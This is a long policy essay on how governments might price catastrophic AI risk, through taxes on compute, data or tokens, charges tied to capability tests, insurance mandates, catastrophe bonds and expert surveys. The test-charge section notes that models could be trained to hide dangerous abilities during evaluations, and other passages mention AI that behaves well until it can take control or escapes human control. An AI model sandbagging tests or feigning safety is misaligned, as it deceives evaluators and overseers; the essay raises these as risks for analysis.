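Sammet and Wale's tax on training data resembles a compute tax. They multiply the size of the dataset by the number of parameters and by a factor for the type of data. For an ordinary language model, the product of the first two is roughly proportional to training compute. They reject a flat fee per byte because it would be expensive for harmless projects, such as counting the most common words on the internet.

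They prefer a charge proportional to model size. Suppose the charge is $1 trillion for a model of the size that officials consider dangerous, and a discovery then makes a model half that size just as dangerous. The smaller model's charge would still be $500 billion under a proportional scheme, but might be only $1 million if charges rose very steeply with size.

Anyone who trains an existing model further would also have to count the data already used to train it. This closes one loophole, but developers could still use distillation. The proposal defines a new model as one whose parameters start out random or all the same, so a distilled model would count as new even though it had learned from a much stronger one. The formula also counts the size of the dataset, so a developer could apparently train on the same data several times and pay no more than for training on it once.

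Development spending is easier to audit, since companies already keep accounts. It also includes costs that a compute measure excludes, such as researchers' pay. But the tax would treat a dollar spent on safety the same as a dollar spent on capability, and a company could reduce its bill by buying finished work from an untaxed partner. As development gets cheaper, a tax set at a fixed percentage of spending would also raise less money for the same level of danger.

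A tax on tokens sold is less closely tied to the risk of catastrophe. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage to the provider's charge for tokens, which only final customers would pay. They worry that providers might count the same text as fewer tokens, hide the tokens a model uses for reasoning, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Cloud companies would check the counts against their own records. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard rate, and as a last resort inspectors would examine the model itself. Companies that run open models on their own machines would be harder to tax.

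Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a steadier tax base than operations. If a developer halves the operations needed to write a web page, a tax on operations also halves, but a fixed charge per token raises the same amount because the page still takes the same number of tokens. This is a good argument for a fixed charge per token, but not for a tax set as a percentage of the bill, which falls whenever the price falls.

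They also expect a token tax to do little harm to innovation, because it does not tax model development. That is an advantage in a tax on AI's economic effects but a defect in a risk levy, since someone asking for help with homework would pay and a company training a dangerous internal model would not. Revenue is the easiest base to measure, but it has a similar defect, because a developer that let anyone download a dangerous model for free would owe nothing.

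### Charging for test results

A levy could instead depend on what a model can do. Before release, an outside organisation would test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or copy itself onto other computers. The test results would probably track the risk more closely than any measure of size, and they could also reflect precautions if the organisation tested the model's safeguards.

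Suppose that, in the four-group illustration, models in groups B and D show a dangerous ability and those in A and C do not. A levy of $1 billion per unit of compute plus $3 billion for showing the ability would match the harm in every group. Real tests would be much less accurate, but they could still improve a levy on compute by distinguishing between runs of similar size.

But each developer in groups B and D would then be willing to spend up to $3 billion to get a better result. Some would remove the dangerous ability. Others might train the model to refuse during tests, or to perform badly on questions like those in the test, while leaving the ability intact. The testers would therefore need to keep their questions secret, change them often and try to bring out abilities that a model does not show at first. Testing would also have to be compulsory, because otherwise the cheapest way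 to avoid the charge would be to skip the tests.

Tests also come late, since a model may be dangerous during training or internal use, before anyone has finished testing it. Testers can also only look for dangers they have thought of. A government could reduce the problem of late testing by charging for compute when training starts and refunding part of the money if the tests go well. The refund would give developers a reason to cooperate with the testers, and the charge would apply even to a model that never reached the market.

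### When dearer compute reduces safety

Developers also need computation for safety research, so a levy on compute makes safety more expensive too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who are racing to build the best system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while better safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. The two outputs are

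*performance: p = BX*ₚ*^β*

*safety: s = AX*ₛ*^α / p^θ*

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute used for performance and safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each. Safety is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

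If the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes the outcome safer only if

*θ > α/β*

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's safety by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the effect depends on *θ*. When *θ* is 2, doubling compute raises the chance to about 14%, so a higher compute price would reduce the risk. When *θ* is 0.5, doubling lowers the chance to about 8.5%, so a higher price would make a disaster more likely.

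Nobody has measured *θ* for catastrophic risks. It would be high if more capable systems were much harder to understand and control, as many people who worry about AI expect. As a possible example of a low *θ*, Jensen and colleagues cite research in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved in similar ways as the models grew. They solved their model on a computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove their results in general. The model also assumes that developers can't drop out of the race and don't benefit from winning it sooner, so it leaves out two ways a levy might reduce risk.

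The risk also depends on whether developers pay different prices. A very large discount for one developer makes disaster unlikely in the model, because rivals can no longer compete and the leader can concentrate on safety. A small discount may increase the danger by leading the others to neglect safety to keep up. When *θ* is high, helping the weaker developer tends to be worse than helping the stronger one, because closely matched rivals compete harder. This counts against exempting developers just behind the leaders from a levy, even though that might seem fair.

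The simplest remedy would be to exempt compute used for safety, or to give a credit for safety spending, as the writer Sebastian Mallaby proposes. But the same experiment can often improve both safety and performance, and developers would have a strong incentive to label it safety research. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the model by one of its creators, describes a general change in price as unpromising and suggests discounts for developers that pass a safety audit. Auditors would assess the results of the safety work, so the tax office would not need to decide which computation counted as safety.

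### The case against taxing compute

In June 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published four objections to compute taxes in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. Two of them concern taxes meant to raise revenue or protect workers. ITIF argues that such a tax would do little to protect government revenue, because machines have not been taking a growing share of national income. It calculates that workers' share, about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. It also considers mass unemployment extremely unlikely, since at most about 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. Neither argument affects the case for a risk levy, which does not depend on AI replacing workers.

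The objection about productivity applies to any levy that makes AI more expensive. American productivity often grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s, but official forecasts put growth at only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035. ITIF expects AI to help close this gap and fears that a tax would discourage its use, especially by small firms. It says costs would rise in fields such as drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection.

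The strength of this objection depends on what is taxed. A tax on tokens or on all computation would raise the cost of every weather forecast that uses AI. A levy on frontier training would not make existing models more expensive to run, though it would delay better ones. ITIF does not discuss catastrophic risk, so it does not weigh the lost productivity against it.

ITIF also objects that a tax would send investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. It cites Brazil and Mexico as newly popular sites for data centres, and the United Arab Emirates' long-standing ambitions. Such leakage lowers the right rate for a risk levy too, but a government can still charge companies that train their models abroad and sell them in its market.

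## Premiums set by insurers, investors or surveyed experts

Somebody has to estimate the risk to set the rate of a levy, whether it falls on compute or on test results. Several proposals would move this job from the regulator to insurers or investors, who lose money if their estimates are wrong, or to experts whom the government pays for honest answers.

### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer bases a policy's premium on the expected loss. It adds the cost of capital, since investors want a return on the money it holds in reserve for bad years. If it doubts its estimate of the chance of a claim, it adds a margin called an ambiguity loading. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy limit, the most the insurer will pay. For catastrophic AI risks, Trout expects insurers either to refuse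 coverage or to charge more than 10% of the limit.

A premium is a poor substitute for a risk levy because the policy limit caps what the insurer can lose. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that the law requires a developer to carry $10 billion of cover for a frontier run that adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The insurer's expected loss from the catastrophe is $10,000. The expected harm to the public is $4 billion, 400,000 times as much, but the insurer has no reason to include harm above the limit in the premium.

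The cost of capital would make the actual premium much higher than $10,000. If the insurer reserved the whole $10 billion for a year, and its investors wanted 5% more than they could earn safely elsewhere, this alone would add $500 million to the premium. A charge of this size would reduce the number of runs in the illustrative example from 100 to 95. But it would hardly reward safety, because a developer that made catastrophe ten times less likely would save only $9,000.

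An insurer would care much more about smaller accidents. If the same run also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $10 million, and the insurer would pay for a cheap precaution that halved it. Insurance can therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe to the extent that the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident.

### Exclusions since 2025

Insurers are mostly trying to avoid AI risk, as the think tank CSIS describes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced templates for excluding generative AI in 2025, and its exclusion for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have asked to adopt AI exclusions, and by April state regulators had approved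 over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble finding cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and specialist AI insurers offer at most $50 million per customer. Insurers fear correlated losses more than any single large claim. An insurer of 10,000 houses can expect only a few fires a year, but if 10,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, one fault could make all of them claim at once.

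Insurers may never use some of the exclusions. AIG obtained the right to use one but has no current plans to do so. CSIS also cites two insurance-law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Their view is plausible for ordinary claims, but most cyber policies still have small limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, even though customers want more cover.

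### The layers of nuclear insurance

American insurers also refused to cover nuclear power plants at first, and utilities were unwilling to build plants without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators carry insurance and limited their total liability. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the amounts available after an accident:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the site, in return for yearly premiums | $500 million |
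| Retrospective premiums | All 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million each, after the accident | $15.0 billion |
| Possible surcharge | The same reactors, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |

The total is $15.5 billion without the surcharge and a little over $16 billion with it, the latter being the figure in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) provides the primary cover, and according to ANI the $500 million is a lifetime limit for each site.

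Only the primary layer works like an advance charge. Operators promise to pay the much larger second layer later, but do not have to set the money aside. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, object that this leaves the whole industry carrying a large uninsured risk.

The problem would be worse in AI, which has far fewer leading companies. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match the nuclear pool, and a disaster might ruin all of them at once. Even if they paid in full, $15 billion is less than four millionths of the $4 quadrillion loss in the illustrative example.

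CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar system for AI, with federal money above the industry's own. It cites an industry report that suggests about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions. It also warns that the comparison with nuclear power has limits, because reactors are in known locations and an accident at one plant is a single local event, while a faulty AI model could do damage in thousands of businesses. These differences matter less for a levy on frontier training runs, since only a few companies carry them out.

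The nuclear industry also provides the best evidence that insurers can estimate a disputed risk. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government report at the time estimated one in 20,000, a rate 50 times lower. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. American Nuclear Insurers also inspects plants and charges more for those with poor engineering ratings. Trout notes that these ratings agree fairly well with the government's safety reports.

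Some of that accuracy may have been luck, because premiums include a margin for ambiguity, so probabilities calculated from them tend to be too high. Nuclear insurers could also learn from experience. Ninety-five reactors accumulate 400 reactor-years in a little over four years, so an insurer that badly misjudged a risk of that size would soon find out. An insurer covering a one-in-a-million risk from a frontier run would not get that feedback.

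### Paying for terrorism afterwards

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Many stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices steeply, and the price Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe how the programme shares losses. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer first pays a deductible, set as a percentage of its premiums. If total losses pass a threshold, the federal government pays most of the rest. If insured losses stay below limits set by law, the Treasury must then recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial premiums.

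Surcharging all commercial premiums afterwards is a reasonable way to pay for an attack that nobody in the insurance system caused. Applied to AI, it would give developers little reason to be careful, because the developer responsible for a disaster would pay hardly more than anyone else. After human extinction, there would also be no premiums to surcharge.

Carpenter and colleagues want to copy a different part of the terrorism programme, in which the Treasury invents a detailed attack once a year and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

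A similar exercise for AI would improve estimates of the loss, but it would not produce a probability, the more disputed half of the levy formula, because the insurers only estimate what a given disaster would cost. It could still prevent the common mistake of pricing a catastrophe without having thought about it. Trout finds that insurers price catastrophes fairly well if they have thought about them and very badly if they have not. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with Covid-19, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

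### A narrow and deep mandate

Trout argues that whether compulsory insurance would make AI safer depends on the details of the law. If the law required many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, and wait to set their prices from claims. The largest companies would use a *pure captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive can satisfy the law, but it provides no independent judgement of the risk.

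Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks, but it would require cover of about $2 billion or more. Policies could not exclude harms such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Pure captives and insurers with weak finances would not qualify.

No such insurance exists today. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail well before cover reached $2 billion. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a *mutual*, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, it could make insurance companies cover the risk jointly, at a higher price. Either way, there would probably be only one insurer. It would benefit from safety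 research whichever developer used the results, and it could insist on strict inspections without losing customers to a more lenient rival.

If the price were 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, a twentieth of the levy on a single run in the illustrative example. Trout doubts that the size of the policy matters much beyond a certain point, because developers and insurers would take roughly the same precautions against a very large loss as against an even larger one. That may be true of security against hackers, but it seems less likely to be true of precautions against a system that behaves well until it can take control. Trout also suggests that a government backstop could charge for the uninsurable part of the risk, much like a Pigouvian tax.

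Another weakness of a mutual is that its owners, the developers, would have little reason to charge one another for catastrophe if they all thought it very unlikely. The rule about strong finances would help only with losses that could make the mutual insolvent but that the agencies rating it would survive.

### What cyber insurance suggests

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. Their evidence comes from more than two decades of cyber insurance. Victims often kept quiet about attacks, so insurers had little data. Attackers also kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected wave of ransomware claims led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

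Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they were reluctant to ask for more in case customers went elsewhere. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Insurers sometimes put more effort into limiting customers' legal liability than into preventing attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be at least as bad for AI, and would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents.

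Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as a second login step. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, also argues that crude premiums are still useful. A premium that rises with the size of a company's operations gives the company a reason to do less of a risky activity, even if it gains nothing from doing it more carefully.

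That is a fair defence of insurance, but a weak argument for letting insurers set a risk levy. A premium that depends mainly on revenue has the same faults as a revenue tax, and a tax office could collect that tax without an insurer. Trout's single insurer would at least remove the pressure to keep inspections light. But Schwarcz and Wolff's objection about missing data would remain, and it is strongest for catastrophes that have never happened.

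### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

Insurers pass some of their largest risks to investors through catastrophe bonds, mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. A developer sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. Investors put in money, which the entity keeps in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. Investors get their money back when the bond ends unless a disaster happens first, in which case some or all of it goes towards the damage.

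The coupon has to be well above the expected loss to attract investors:

*coupon rate = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)*

The expected loss is the share of their money that investors lose in an average year, which AI Frontiers assumes is 2%. The risk multiple has historically been about two to five, but AI Frontiers uses four to six because AI is so uncertain. These assumptions give a coupon of 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

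The bond also needs a trigger, a rule that decides when investors lose their money:

| Trigger | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Accurate | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set level | Fast | The event may not match the real harm |
| AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total | No dispute over which developer was responsible | Careless developers share the cost with careful ones |

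To reward safety, the coupon would include a surcharge linked to an independent index of each developer's safety practices. But the people who compiled the index would have to judge how much risk each practice removes, the same judgement that a regulator finds so hard. Unlike the investors, the compilers would not directly lose money if they were wrong.

Investors might at least agree on the total risk, but a bond's coupon is a misleading guide to it. With AI Frontiers' figures, an official who took a 12% coupon for the expected loss would overestimate it sixfold. The gap between coupon and expected loss could be even wider for AI than for hurricanes, because a serious AI accident would probably also make technology shares fall. Investors would then lose on the bond just when their other investments were doing badly, so they would want a higher coupon. AI Frontiers suggests that a failure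 to sell the bonds at plausible prices would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not trust the trigger.

### An outcome after which nobody collects

These difficulties concern disasters that leave markets working. Human extinction is different, because no price can reveal how likely investors think it is.

Suppose a government bond costs $100 and pays back $104 next year. A developer offers a bond on the same terms, except that it pays nothing if everyone dies. The government bond would be worthless then too, so an investor has no reason to prefer one to the other, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two. A contract that paid $1 million upon human extinction would likewise be worth nothing to anybody, however likely extinction was.

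A general fear of extinction could still affect other prices, for instance if people saved less because they did not expect to grow old. But an official could not infer from those prices how much one developer's run added to the risk. In the illustrative example, only Americans die, so foreigners could in theory trade a bond on the catastrophe, but they would have to believe they could still collect their money after a disaster that killed everyone in the world's largest economy.

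AI Frontiers argues that its bonds would also make extinction less likely. They could if the safety index rewarded the right precautions, but investors would then be pricing smaller disasters, and the developer's incentive to avoid extinction would come entirely from the index.

### Paying experts for honest answers

Trout's earlier proposal, a compulsory fee on each training run, would work even if nobody could collect a payout after a catastrophe. Every developer above a threshold of effective compute would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee based on the risk. In return, the government would take over liability for disasters that no insurer covers. The indemnity is worthless for extinction, since the government could not pay either, so the part of the fee charged for extinction risk is a tax.

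A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be. The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, of independent experts and the developers. Respondents would typically estimate how likely an AI system trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a given disaster within a given time. The fees would stay fixed until the next survey, and a developer that skipped the last one could not train a new frontier model. Trout hopes developers would reveal what they privately know about the danger without having to reveal how their systems work.

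Normally, a government could reward forecasters for being right, but it cannot wait for a catastrophe to check these answers. Trout therefore uses the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer, such as a band of probabilities, and also predicts what share of the others will choose each band. In its simplest form, the score of someone who chose band *k* is

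*score = ln(s*ₖ */ g*ₖ*) + Σ s*ⱼ *ln(p*ⱼ */ s*ⱼ*)*

Here *s*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose band *k*, and *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for it. The sum runs over all bands *j*, and *p*ⱼ is the share that the respondent predicted for band *j*.

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people expected. If 20% of respondents choose a band, but respondents predicted on average that 10% would, each person who chose it earns ln(0.20/0.10) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The second part rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

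The method works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose that either 60% or 20% of experts will conclude from the evidence that the risk is high, and that these two possibilities are equally likely. An expert who concludes that the risk is high should now think the 60% figure more likely, and should expect 50% of the others to agree. An expert who concludes that the risk is low should expect only 33% to say "high". Each therefore expects their own view to be more common than the other expert does. If everyone else is honest, each can also expect a higher score on the first part by being honest. The first expert can expect 0.11 points for saying "high" and −0.19 for saying "low", while the second can expect 0.05 points for saying "low" and −0.28 for saying "high".

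However, experts can answer honestly and still be wrong, and if they all share the same bias, the method will reward them for reporting it. An official would also have to decide how to average the answers, and in the illustrative example that choice alone can change the levy from $4 billion to $135 billion.

### When lying pays more than the survey

Developers have a reason to understate the risk, because they pay the fee. Suppose the government in the illustrative example surveys 100 people and charges according to their average answer. A surveyed developer that believes a run adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, but answers zero, lowers the fee on each run by $40 million. If the lie lowers its score by 0.3 points, as it would for the first expert in the previous example, the government has to pay more than about $130 million per point to make honesty worthwhile. The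 required payment is higher if the developer plans several runs.

Trout accepts that the payments might have to be very large. That would be a problem for the other respondents, because in the simplest form of the method the scores add up to zero. Suppose everyone expects 60% of respondents to choose the lowest of three bands, 30% the middle one and 10% the highest, but the actual shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. Those who honestly chose the lowest band score about −0.23. At $130 million per point, each would owe the government $30 million. To persuade anyone to take part, the government would have to promise everybody a flat payment of about $30 million, which would cost $3 billion for 100 people.

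Trout's other, cheaper solution is for the government to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee. The developer would then gain nothing for itself by understating the risk. Developers could still agree to give low answers to reduce one another's fees, but each would be tempted to break the agreement and raise its rivals' fees. Trout sees this temptation as a safeguard, but it also gives every developer a reason to exaggerate the risk, so the government would still not get honest answers unless the payments were large enough.

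To discourage secret agreements, Trout would impose heavy fines, reward whistleblowers and ensure that independent experts far outnumbered developers. But independent experts may also care about the result. In the illustrative example, if one expert in 100 answered 1 in 4,000, the average levy would rise by $10 billion, enough to stop every run. An expert who wanted to stop AI development might give up the survey payment to raise the levy, and one who thought AI would cure their child's disease might give it up to lower it.

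Respondents also have to predict the other answers from their own private knowledge, so Trout would forbid them to survey experts themselves shortly before the official survey. But the results of surveys asking AI researchers and forecasters about catastrophe are already public. These surveys would weaken the link between respondents' own opinions and their predictions of others' answers, and the government could hardly ban them all.

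The experimental evidence comes from much easier questions. In a 2013 study that Trout cites, Ray Weaver and Drazen Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, including some that did not exist. People whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when the experimenters also paid them to exaggerate. The result is encouraging, but people know whether they have heard of a brand, and the sums were tiny compared with the fee on a frontier run. Trout agrees that the method needs more tests.

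Trout would spend the fees on safety research through matching grants, using a method called quadratic financing. To set a project's total funding, the government takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that would help several developers but that each would rather someone else paid for.

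### Paying people before the apocalypse

A fee can also go directly to the people at risk. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Nate Soares argues that endangering others without being able to compensate them is an indirect form of theft. Since nobody could be paid after extinction, he says developers should pay everyone in advance. In his illustrative example, each American would receive about $12 for a run that added a one-in-a-million risk.

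Someone still has to choose the probability of catastrophe. One reader calculates that if the chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100 is 0.38%, and the world is worth 20 years of its economic output, AI companies should together pay about $100 billion a year. Other readers point out that a central authority would have to set such a price, because no insurer would ever face a claim that could show the price was wrong.

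Soares starts from a voluntary trade, in which people accept money for bearing a risk. If every person had to agree, a single refusal could stop all frontier development. One reader would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but would refuse any amount if already worth $50 million. A government could instead fix one payment for everybody, but people who would have refused it would bear the risk without their consent, as under an ordinary tax.

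Developers might also offer promises instead of money. The reader who made the calculation imagines a company that plans to keep 10% of the universe and leave the rest to humanity. It could settle its bill by promising to keep only 9%, which would be worth far more than $100 billion on paper, without changing how it builds its AI. Soares replied that the post was meant to make a point about what developers owe, and agreed that it was not a complete proposal.

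### The price of a dangerous virus

Scientists who study dangerous viruses face a similar problem. In 2012, research groups announced they had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters thought the work would help people prepare for a pandemic, and critics feared it would start one. The American government paused funding for such research and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. The study quantified the risk of a laboratory accident but described the benefits only in words.

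*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed pricing only the risk. In the 2017 version, Farquhar and colleagues explain that research funders would add this price to a project's cost and then decide, as they always do, whether the science was worth the money. A Pigouvian levy similarly puts a price on the risk and leaves whoever pays it to decide whether the project is worth the total cost.

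They compare requiring laboratories to buy liability insurance with having the government commission its own estimate and charge laboratories the expected cost. Insurers have a financial reason to resist political pressure, but no insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so their liability would need a limit. Insurance also works badly for deliberate misuse, because courts would struggle to decide whether a paper's authors were liable if terrorists used it to make a virus. The government's estimate could include that risk, which the American study found to be at least as large as the risk of accidents.

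For the worst AI risks, the same reasoning favours a central estimate, because misuse is a large part of the danger and no insurer could cover the loss. But that estimate is harder to make for AI than for virus research. Virus experts can break a laboratory accident into steps, such as a worker becoming infected and a failure to contain the outbreak, and estimate many of them from past accidents and disease models. Nobody has comparable records for an AI system that escapes human control.

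Farquhar and colleagues also worry that laboratories would hide accidents if reporting them raised their premiums. They suggest leaving recent accidents out of the central estimate, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums because of them. This choice would be harder for an AI levy, because near-misses are among the few observations officials could use to detect that their rate was wrong.

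## Rules that need no agreed probability

Insurers, investors and surveyed experts would all have to produce a probability of catastrophe before anyone could charge for it. Governments have priced other hazards without one, by starting from something easier to measure or agree on. Five rules of this kind might suit AI:

| Rule | What goes in | How the charge comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Target first | A politically chosen limit on the activity | Officials raise the price until the activity falls to the limit |
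| Relative risk | How much more damage one firm's failure would do than another's | The more damaging firm must be safer in proportion |
| Evidence-linked rate | A formula and an indicator of harm | The rate moves with the indicator |
| Refundable deposit | The worst possible damage | The firm gets its money back as it shows that the damage will not happen |
| Charge with credit | A percentage of development cost | The firm subtracts part of its spending on safety |

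Each rule moves the disagreement about probability to some other decision, which may be easier or harder to make.

### Choose a target, then find the price

Baumol and Oates (1971) complained in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* that, half a century after Pigou, economists still could not measure the damage that his taxes were supposed to equal. The right tax equals the damage that one more unit would do once pollution had fallen to its best level, not the damage it does today. In their example, a factory does 50 cents of damage per unit of output now but would do 20 cents with the right smoke controls. The right tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would cut output too far.

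"The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment" (Baumol and Oates, 1971) proposes that a government choose an acceptable standard, such as a maximum level of sulphur dioxide in a city's air, and tax emissions to meet it. If the air is still too dirty, the government raises the tax. Officials can tell whether the tax is high enough by measuring the air, so they do not have to estimate the damage from pollution.

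This method also meets the standard at the lowest cost. Suppose a city wants to halve its emissions. Ordering every factory to cut by half is wasteful if one can cut a tonne for a tenth of what it costs another. With a single tax, each factory cuts until the next tonne would cost more than the tax, so the factory with lower costs does most of the cutting. Baumol and Oates cite a case in which uniform charges would have cleaned up water for about half the cost of direct controls. The tax keeps the total cost lowest even if firms pursue growth instead of profit, as long as they minimise their costs and cannot influence the prices of what they buy. The second condition is doubtful for frontier AI developers, because a few of them buy a large share of the most advanced chips. Tradable permits emerged at the same time and for the same reasons, according to Berta's history of the idea, *Efficiency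 Without Optimality*.

Britain values carbon this way to assess policies, though it doesn't charge emitters that amount. Officials used to base the value on an estimate of climate damage, which gave £25.50 a tonne for 2007. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) replaced this with the cost of the most expensive cuts needed to meet Britain's emissions targets, because estimates of the damage were too uncertain. The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) kept the method but applied it to a stricter target, net zero emissions by 2050. The value for 2025 is £273 a tonne, plus or minus 50%, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025). It rises to £398 by 2050 because the cheapest cuts come first.

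Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Net Zero Carbon Prices*, propose a similar method for setting an actual carbon price. The government chooses a year for reaching net zero and a path towards it, then uses a model to estimate the price that would keep emissions on that path for the next few years. It updates the estimate periodically. The American price for 2025 would be $32 a tonne for a 2060 target, $52 for 2050 and $93 for 2040. The method doesn't rely on estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which range from less than $0 to more than $2,000 and could justify almost any policy. Kaufman, quoted in State of the Planet (2020), calls climate risks "far too complex for credible comprehensive damage estimates".

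Choosing a target can still leave a wide range of prices. Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2019 report in which the global carbon price needed in 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C ranges from $135 to $6,050 a tonne. They prefer to look only a few years ahead because many such estimates depend on guesses about distant technology.

Officials still need some idea of the damage to choose the target. The Department of Energy and Climate Change expected to base this choice on damage estimates, political judgement and the results of international negotiations. In *Peer Review Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, Helm (2009) agreed that the new method was right for finding the cheapest way to meet a target, but thought damage costs remained relevant to efficiency.

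In the illustrative example, a government could aim for 60 frontier runs. It might start with a levy of $2 billion, see 80 runs, and raise the rate until the number fell to 60, at $4 billion. But 60 is the best number only if each run does $4 billion of harm, so choosing it means accepting the middle estimate. Climate policy has a natural target, because temperatures roughly stabilise when net emissions reach zero, but nobody knows of a similar level for AI training other than zero runs. The 20 extra runs would also have happened before the government corrected the rate, whereas a cap could have prevented them.

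Baumol and Oates would use arbitrary standards only where an activity clearly does serious harm and reducing it is not hugely expensive. AI does not meet these conditions as long as experts disagree so widely. In the illustrative example, cutting the number of runs from 100 to 60 gains $80 billion if the middle estimate is right and nearly $16 trillion if the highest is, but loses $78 billion if the lowest is. People can tolerate a somewhat arbitrary target if they agree there is too much of something, but those who accept the lowest estimate do not think there is too much AI.

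### Make the more damaging firm safer

Since 2015, the Federal Reserve has required the largest American banks to hold additional capital, meaning money from shareholders that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. This surcharge is not a levy, because the bank keeps the money, but a levy could use a similar calculation. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* explains the method it chose. Fed staff also considered weighing all the social costs and benefits of the capital, but the Fed rejected that approach partly because it needed more precise estimates than anyone could make.

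The method compares each giant bank with a *reference bank*, which is large but not large enough to endanger the financial system. The expected loss from failure should be the same for both. If the giant's failure would do five times as much damage, its chance of failure must be a fifth as high. The necessary surcharge, as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by their risk, is

*surcharge = 2.18 × ln(giant's damage score / reference bank's damage score)*

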